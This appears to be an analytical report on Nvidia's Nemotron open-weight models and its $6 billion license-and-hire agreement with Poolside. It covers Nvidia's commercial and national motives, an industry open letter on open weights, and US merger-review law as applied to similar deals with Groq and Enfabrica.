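The research firm SemiAnalysis criticized this arrangement in July, after K3 had far outscored Nemotron 3 Ultra. *SemiAnalysis：Kimi K3碾压英伟达最强开源模型，美国委员会模式失灵*, by 张, summarizes the firm's argument that Chinese labs compete with one another and copy what works, so they try many designs, while a single committee settles on one design and tends toward groupthink, and one member's mistake hurts everybody. SemiAnalysis wrote that Mistral had made an error in Nemotron's pre-training, and that some members kept their best ideas, datasets and tests to themselves. It proposed that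 Nvidia set up at least three competing coalitions, isolated from one another.

The claims about Mistral and hoarding are based on what SemiAnalysis says it has learned. The benchmark gap is weak support for the theory because K3 has five times as many parameters as Ultra, so it might have scored higher however Nvidia organized the work.

Even so, the incentive problem is believable. Several members sell their own models or coding tools, which gives them good reason to keep their best data out of a model that competitors can download. The Poolside agreement avoids this problem because Nvidia is paying for the complete system, and the engineers who know its secrets would be Nvidia employees with nothing to gain by holding back. The agreement does less to prevent groupthink, since Nvidia plans to put the engineers on Nemotron rather than on a competing team.

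### What Nvidia announced on December 1

Nvidia gave its first firm schedule for Nemotron 4 at a conference in Washington on December 1, 2026, eight days after Huang returned as chief executive.

Huang resigned on November 12, according to Voltgrid News' *Jensen Huang* (2026), and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over in the interim. On November 17 the board ruled out his return. Six days later it voted unanimously to bring him back, according to Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026). Huang is again president, chief executive and a director, and Harvey Jones chairs the board. A committee of independent directors is still investigating after reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort, according to NVIDIA. Hintze, in *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, suspects that Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 this early to be in the news for its products again.

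No Nemotron 4 model is available yet:

| Model | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | Released in June |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | 8B | Promised for mid-December |
| Nemotron 4 Super | Not announced | Promised for early 2027 |
| Nemotron 4 Ultra | Not announced; probably the version of 1T or more | Promised for later, no date |
| Nemotron 4 Lightning | Not announced | Promised for later, no date |

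The first model will therefore miss the late fall date that employees had hoped for, and it is probably not the one meant to compete with K3. Nemotron 3 Super was about the size of Laguna S 2.1, and if Nvidia keeps the same tiers, Nemotron 4 Super will also be far smaller than K3. Nvidia intends Super for agents that work for long periods on code and office tasks, Ultra for harder problems and Lightning for cheap routine jobs, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). Nemotron 3.5 Decision instead sorts requests, for example by whether a customer's complaint needs a larger model or a person.

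Nvidia's main claim for Super is that it delivers up to five times the token throughput of comparable models on coding, math and multilingual tests, with "frontier accuracy." Throughput is the number of tokens a system handles per second, and it largely determines what a token costs. If a server costs $20 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens a second, it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at about $2.78 per million. At 10,000 tokens a second, the cost drops to 56 cents per million.

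This would matter a great deal to customers who now choose DeepSeek for its price. But "up to" describes the best case, and Nvidia has not said clearly which models it compared. The announcement as reported does not include a score against Kimi K3. Hintze notes that there are no independent benchmarks, and outsiders can't test the model until it is released.

In the summary that opens its press release, Nvidia credits data and expertise from the Coalition, including new cybersecurity partners, but does not mention Poolside. Neither IT之家 nor Hintze mentions Poolside in covering the announcement. This could be because the agreement had not closed, the engineers arrived too late to shape Super, or Nvidia does not name suppliers whose software it licenses. Poolside's influence, if any, would more likely show up in Ultra.

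Moonshot has retired K3 in favor of K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek has released V4.1 Flash. Even if Nvidia matches the K3 of July 2026 sometime in 2027, its competitors will already have newer models.

Nvidia may find it easier to lead on openness. Hintze points out that Nvidia publishes some of Nemotron's training data and methods along with the weights. A bank or ministry that wants to know what went into a model could inspect more of this material with Nemotron than with Laguna.

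### Why a chipmaker gives models away

Nvidia's commercial motive for offering a free model is to sell more chips. Every model needs chips to run, and a free one brings in companies that could never train their own. Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese technology research institute, gave Global Times this explanation, and 杨 and 박 give similar ones.

A small increase in Nvidia's sales would pay for the agreement. If half of every extra dollar of sales were profit, Nvidia would need $12 billion in additional sales to recover the $6 billion fee, or about 3% of one year's revenue at the rate of the July quarter.

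It is less certain that Nemotron would cause those sales. A company that replaces DeepSeek with Nemotron on the same Nvidia servers buys no new chips. And if Super really is five times as fast as the alternatives, each job needs only a fifth of the chip time, so total use would have to grow more than fivefold before Nvidia sold more chips. Nvidia is betting on that growth, and the bet has looked good so far because its revenue has kept climbing while the price of using AI has fallen sharply.

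The second motive is to have a wider range of customers. Much of the demand for AI computing comes from a few companies, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and some of them are designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. A thousand mid-sized companies running Nemotron couldn't do that. This seems a better reason for an *American* open model than chip sales in general, because Nvidia can't count on Chinese models to spread its hardware forever. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Global Times that people had once wrongly assumed China would need Nvidia's chips for training. If the most popular open models someday run best on Chinese chips, their success will stop helping Nvidia.

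Building models also helps Nvidia design chips. Huang said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2026 that building them lets Nvidia see how model designs are changing two or three years before the matching hardware is due, according to *Open-Source AI*, a set of online notes.

### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

In public, Huang puts more weight on the national interest. On July 24 he posted on X for the first time, to share an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. All the signatories are organizations, and Huang introduced it as a letter that Nvidia had signed, though press accounts often call it his. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft shepherded it.

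The signatories first cite the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet and many military systems. They argue that American leadership in AI will likewise be "judged not by one frontier AI model" but by how far an open ecosystem spreads through the economy. Organizations could then reserve expensive frontier models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialized ones for everything else. They could also keep their own data and avoid depending on one provider. The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

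They defend distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, as a normal technique, and say unlawful extraction from closed models calls for targeted laws. The distinction matters because advanced Chinese models have been accused of copying the top American ones, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026).

The letter never mentions China, but Fortune (2026) presented it as a call for open models after Kimi, and it appeared four days after the reports of a possible ban. Any rule against Chinese open weights might also restrict American ones, so the signatories had an interest in stopping it whatever they thought of K3. The first 25 included Meta, IBM and Palantir, as well as two European labs, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which probably did not sign mainly to support American leadership. Anthropic did not sign, but Amazon and OpenAI were among the 235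 signatories by August 2.

On safety, the signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model. The argument about defenders is strong for software security, where a defender can scan and patch code with the same model an attacker would use, but weaker where attack is easier than defense. The signatories don't specify in the letter how capable a model would have to be before it was too dangerous to publish, though even Kant accepts that such a limit must exist.

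The national case doesn't fully justify Nemotron in particular. If the goal is diffusion, American companies are already spreading AI through the economy by running DeepSeek cheaply on their own servers. An American model is necessary only if depending on Chinese labs is itself a risk. It plausibly is, because those labs can change their license or stop publishing weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both launched models through an API before releasing the weights, and K3.1 Pro's weights were still unpublished in late October. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, addressed this worry when she told Reuters that users need "a foundation they can rely on from one generation to the next."

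### Competing with customers

The commercial objection is that Nvidia would compete with the companies that buy its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and a strong free model puts pressure on their prices.

"The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models," Huang wrote on X, according to The State of AI. Nvidia reportedly wants Nemotron 4 to match the best open models, not to surpass the best closed ones. OpenAI's late signature on the letter suggests that it is willing to tolerate open weights in principle.

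These replies address only the hardest tasks. Closed labs also earn money from routine work, which the letter Nvidia signed advises organizations to move to cheaper models. Nemotron could therefore take revenue from OpenAI even if it never beats OpenAI's models on a benchmark. Nvidia is protected in the short run because its customers still need its chips and can't quickly replace them. In the long run, the competition may give those customers another reason to finish their own chips.

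Chinese analysts question whether Nvidia will keep backing open models. Xiang told Global Times that Chinese companies had put Nvidia under "considerable pressure" and that it was anxious about talk of an AI bubble. Chen called the Poolside deal a defensive move that Nvidia might abandon once the pressure eases. Chen thinks the American industry hasn't changed course, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still treat their model weights as what protects their business.

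They are right about the pressure, since Nvidia itself judged in early 2025 that American open models had fallen behind. But Nvidia launched the Coalition four months before K3 came out, so it was not simply reacting to that one model. Chen's prediction also fits poorly with the reason Chen gives for a chipmaker wanting models to spread. Nvidia would still have that reason if Chinese labs retreated, and it will want a broader customer base for at least as long as its biggest buyers are designing chips to replace its own.

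## Licensing and hiring in place of a purchase

A company that wants to buy another for $6 billion must normally notify the US government and wait before closing the deal. Nvidia and Poolside may have avoided these requirements for most of their agreement, because Nvidia took a license and made job offers instead of buying the company. Nvidia had made two similar agreements before, and the Justice Department is investigating one of them.

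### How merger review works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government of acquisitions above a minimum size, which rose to $133.9 million for 2026, according to Albertson, Ensign and Mommers (2026), in *FTC Publishes Upward Adjustments of HSR and Related Thresholds for 2026*. For some deals, the requirement also depends on the size of the companies. Both sides file with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce merger law.

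The companies then usually wait 30 days. If one of the agencies wants to know more, it sends a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies can't close until they have complied and then waited, usually another 30 days. The agency can settle with them, let the deal go ahead or ask a federal court to block it. Congress created this system because finished mergers are hard to undo. Enforcers compared undoing one to "trying to unscramble an omelet," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

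Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. To apply it, antitrust agencies look at whether the companies compete, who else is in the market, and whether the buyer could cut rivals off from something they need.

About 92% of merger filings lead to no investigation, and in fiscal 2024 the agencies challenged only 34 of 2,031 reported deals. But Nvidia could have expected questions. After it agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, the Justice Department began asking whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

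### Why a license and job offers may not count

The HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares, assets, and controlling interests in partnerships and similar businesses. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an Oregon research center that opposes wider filing rules, makes the fullest argument that a non-exclusive license with hiring is none of these.

The FTC office that handles merger filings has consistently held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, however much the buyer pays, because the owner can still license the same technology to the buyer's competitors. Hiring isn't a purchase either. Under the Clayton Act, human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce," and anyone who gets an offer can turn it down.

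Under the government's rule 801.90, the agencies also disregard any device that companies use in order to avoid a filing, such as a middleman who secretly buys on someone else's behalf, and apply the act to the substance of the deal. ICLE argues that a typical license-and-hire deal shows none of the established signs of avoidance.

The disagreement is mostly about whether to judge the parts of a deal separately or together. Poolside's license fee is about 45 times the filing threshold, but neither the license nor the job offers would require a filing on their own. Together, they could transfer to Nvidia most of what made Poolside a competitor.

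The act does cover share purchases like Nvidia's $1 billion one, but it exempts stakes of up to 10% held solely as an investment. Nvidia's new stake of about 7.7%, plus its older shares, might fit under that limit. But Nvidia might struggle to qualify as a passive investor, because it makes competing models and was offering jobs to most of the people who built Poolside's. It could also have bought securities that only later convert into voting shares, which the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) lists among the ways companies complete deals before any review. The type of shares Nvidia is buying is not public, and a filing wouldn't be either, because the agencies generally can't disclose filings.

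### Powers over deals that nobody filed

A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal. The agencies may challenge a completed acquisition under Section 7 even if it was too small to report, though they rarely do. ICLE accepts that they could also use Section 7 against a license that destroys the licensor as a competitor. Winning such a case would be hard, because the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that enforcers would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger.

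Companies that fail to make a required filing can also face penalties. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the investment firm KKR faces a proposed penalty of $250 million for alleged filing violations. Nvidia's sales in the July quarter averaged more than that every six hours.

Undoing a license-and-hire deal may be harder than undoing a merger, because a court could cancel the license but can't order engineers back to their old employer.

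### Groq, Enfabrica and Poolside

Enfabrica makes technology for connecting large numbers of AI chips. Groq designs chips for inference, or running a finished model, and competed directly with Nvidia. The details below come mainly from TNW and a letter Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) sent to Huang in March.

| | Enfabrica | Groq | Poolside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
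| Price | About $900 million | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| License | Non-exclusive, for chip-connection technology | Non-exclusive, for inference chips | Non-exclusive, for the Model Factory |
| Who left | Chief executive and other staff | Founder and chief executive Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra, top engineers | 109 employees have offers |
| Who stayed | Not public | Remaining staff, under new leaders | The founders and remaining staff |
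| Nvidia's equity | A stake of unknown size | Joined a $350 million round in 2026; share not public | $1 billion of new shares |
| Later value of the company | Not public | $3.5 billion, August 2026 | No later price; $12 billion pre-money in the deal itself |

The price of the Groq deal is uncertain. Carlos Méndez of Reuters put it at $17 billion in September. The higher figure might include payments to the people who moved, but neither company has published a breakdown.

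Of the three companies, only Groq has been valued since its deal. The company that remained was worth about half the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued it in September 2025, when it still had its founder and engineers. Half of Poolside's last completed valuation, $3 billion, would be about $1.5 billion. This is only a rough guide because the two businesses are so different, but it makes the $12 billion that Nvidia agreed to look even less like a market price.

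### Why Latent Space called it a "reverse-execuhire"

Poolside's founders stayed and its technical staff received job offers, whereas in deals of this kind the executives usually leave. Latent Space's name for the deal refers to this reversal. In July 2025, for example, Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and the research team. Cognition then bought the rest of the company. In Nvidia's agreement with Groq, the founder also left and others took over.

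This is kinder to the engineers, who don't have to stay behind in a company whose leaders have left. It also makes Poolside look more independent than Groq, because the same people still run it. But competition depends on whether the company can still train good models, and a lab can replace a chief executive more easily than 109 people who know how its software works.

Poolside has one advantage over Groq in its founders, who presumably know the decisions behind the Model Factory and so could hire a new team and start again. But their letter to investors suggests they would rather do something else.

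### The senators' case

Before the Poolside agreement, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden told the heads of the two agencies that licensing and hiring deals work as "de facto mergers." In their letter of February 4, 2026, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), they argued that large companies get a rival's people and technology while apparently escaping the review that a purchase would bring. They expected higher prices and less innovation as the industry consolidates, and asked the agencies to block or reverse any deal that breaks the law.

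In 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million for access to the startup Inflection's models and hired most of its staff. Amazon made a similar agreement with Adept that year, as did Google with Character.AI. In 2025 Google made such a deal with Windsurf, Meta with Scale AI, and Nvidia with Groq.

Scale AI, which prepares training data, is the senators' clearest example of harm. Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. Within weeks, Scale cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, and many others left because they now saw Scale as part of Meta. But those customers were reacting to Meta's large ownership stake, and Nvidia has no comparable stake in Poolside. Windsurf is an awkward example for the senators because its remaining business went to Cognition, which still competes with Google in coding.

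The senators also cited the rule against avoidance, but they replaced its references to the HSR Act with "[antitrust law]," which makes the rule seem broader than it is. The rule determines whether companies had to file under the Act, not whether the underlying deal is legal.

Warren and Blumenthal made a stronger argument in their March letter to Huang. They wrote that a non-exclusive license is worth much less to anyone else once the engineers have left, because Groq will develop its technology more slowly and new advances will happen at Nvidia. They also argued that Nvidia was removing a rival from a field it already dominated, with roughly 90% of the market for high-end data center GPUs. OpenAI had been in talks about using Groq's chips for some inference work, but those talks ended after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

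The senators asked whether Nvidia had chosen the structure to avoid scrutiny. An Nvidia spokesperson replied in the press that the company "did not acquire Groq, which continues to be a separate and ..." the news site Catenaa reported.

### What the FTC inquiry has produced

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced the inquiry in a television interview on January 16, 2026. He said the agency was examining such deals "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He rejected a single rule for all of them but said guidance might follow in the coming months. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, worried that companies hire talented people just to keep them from rivals, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026).

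On March 25 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comment on the filing system. They described a rise in unreported deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable," some of which combine licenses with hiring. They were considering new rules to cover such deals, including certain non-exclusive licenses.

In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed. The agency was still studying whether its powers were sufficient. He said it filled him "with some alarm" that companies kept making such deals. He urged them to file in the ordinary way and promised not to delay lawful mergers.

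As of early December, the inquiry is not publicly known to have produced a new filing rule or a case against a license-and-hire deal. The FTC indicated in May that it would propose revised rules by the end of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026). It has to be careful because a federal court struck down its previous expansion of the filing form in February. The court found that the FTC had neither shown that the benefits outweighed the costs nor named any illegal merger that the longer form would have caught. An appeals court has paused the case until the end of the year while the agencies consider new rules, according to Haynes Boone (2026).

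A rule on licenses would probably face the same demand for evidence, which is hard to collect on unreported deals. It would also require a convincing reason to treat a non-exclusive license as an acquisition.

The Justice Department opened an investigation of the Groq deal soon after its announcement in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, Méndez reported, citing the New York Times. The department might impose a fine but would probably not undo the deal. The senators' letters came later, which suggests that the department acted on its own.

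### The defense, tested against Groq

Nvidia calls the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed." Stanciuc points out that Nvidia is defending the result without saying whether it chose the structure to avoid review. The result also matters, and defenders of these deals make several arguments about it.

Because the license is non-exclusive, Groq still owns its designs and may license them to anyone, including Nvidia's rivals. ICLE adds the condition that the owner must be able to offer rivals equivalent access on commercially meaningful terms. Groq doesn't clearly meet this condition, because no second license of its chip designs is publicly known, and a rival that took one would get the designs without most of the people who made them. Within three months, Nvidia announced a processor using Groq's technology. This is good evidence that Nvidia wanted to use the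 technology and not simply keep it off the market, but it also shows how quickly the lead in developing it moved to Nvidia.

Groq also survived the deal. It raised $650 million afterward, and its $3.5 billion valuation means investors still expect it to earn money. But one of those investors was Nvidia, which had a reason to want Groq to survive while the Justice Department was investigating. Groq may no longer be much of a competitor, since it kept its cloud service, which runs models for customers, but lost the leaders and engineers behind its challenge to Nvidia's chips.

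The argument about investors is the strongest. Nvidia paid $20 billion, almost three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Large payouts encourage people to fund the next startup, which benefits competition. But an ordinary acquisition pays investors too, so the argument supports letting Nvidia make a deal without justifying an exemption from review. A dominant company may also be willing to pay more than anyone else because the purchase removes a rival.

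The last argument for such deals is that they give an exit to a startup without enough computing power. Poolside, which had lost its cluster, fits this argument much better than Groq, which had raised $750 million just before its deal and was in talks with OpenAI. Without Nvidia, Poolside might have fallen behind anyway, and its investors might have got little back.

Merger law recognizes a narrow form of this argument, the failing-firm defense, for a company that is about to collapse and can't find a buyer less harmful to competition. Poolside would probably not have qualified, because it still had 10,000 chips and had released its best model a month earlier. Nvidia had no duty to fund Poolside, and other investors had also held back, but Nvidia could have helped it keep competing. The $2 billion that Poolside had failed to raise was a third of the later license fee.

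### Action on the Poolside deal

As of December 5, 2026, no authority or legislator is publicly known to have acted on the Poolside agreement. 권 wrote on August 24 that the agreement might bring renewed criticism from Congress, but did not report any. Stanciuc mentions it as a similar deal in her article on the Groq investigation, but the Justice Department has not named Poolside.

Nvidia has since faced scrutiny in Washington over other matters. In November senior Democrats opened an investigation into the Trump administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. On December 3 Warren suggested breaking up Nvidia. Common Dreams' *'Too Big and Too Powerful'* (2026) links her remarks to reports of illegal chip sales to China and questions about Huang.

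The lack of a reported investigation into Poolside is weak evidence that regulators approve. The Groq investigation had been running for about eight months before the press reported it, so an investigation of Poolside that began in late August could easily still be secret.

The antitrust case against the Poolside deal would probably be weaker than the one against the Groq deal. Groq was a challenger in the chip market that Nvidia dominates, while Poolside was one of many companies training language models. Ferguson told MLex that this market is "so competitive right now" and that buyers there are more likely to want better products than to eliminate a rival. Nvidia and Poolside competed, since both publish open-weight models, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and several others remain. Regulators would have a better case if they defined the market as American open-weight models for customers that can't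 use Chinese ones, such as defense agencies. Poolside is one of far fewer companies that supply those models, and Nvidia has offered jobs to most of its technical team.
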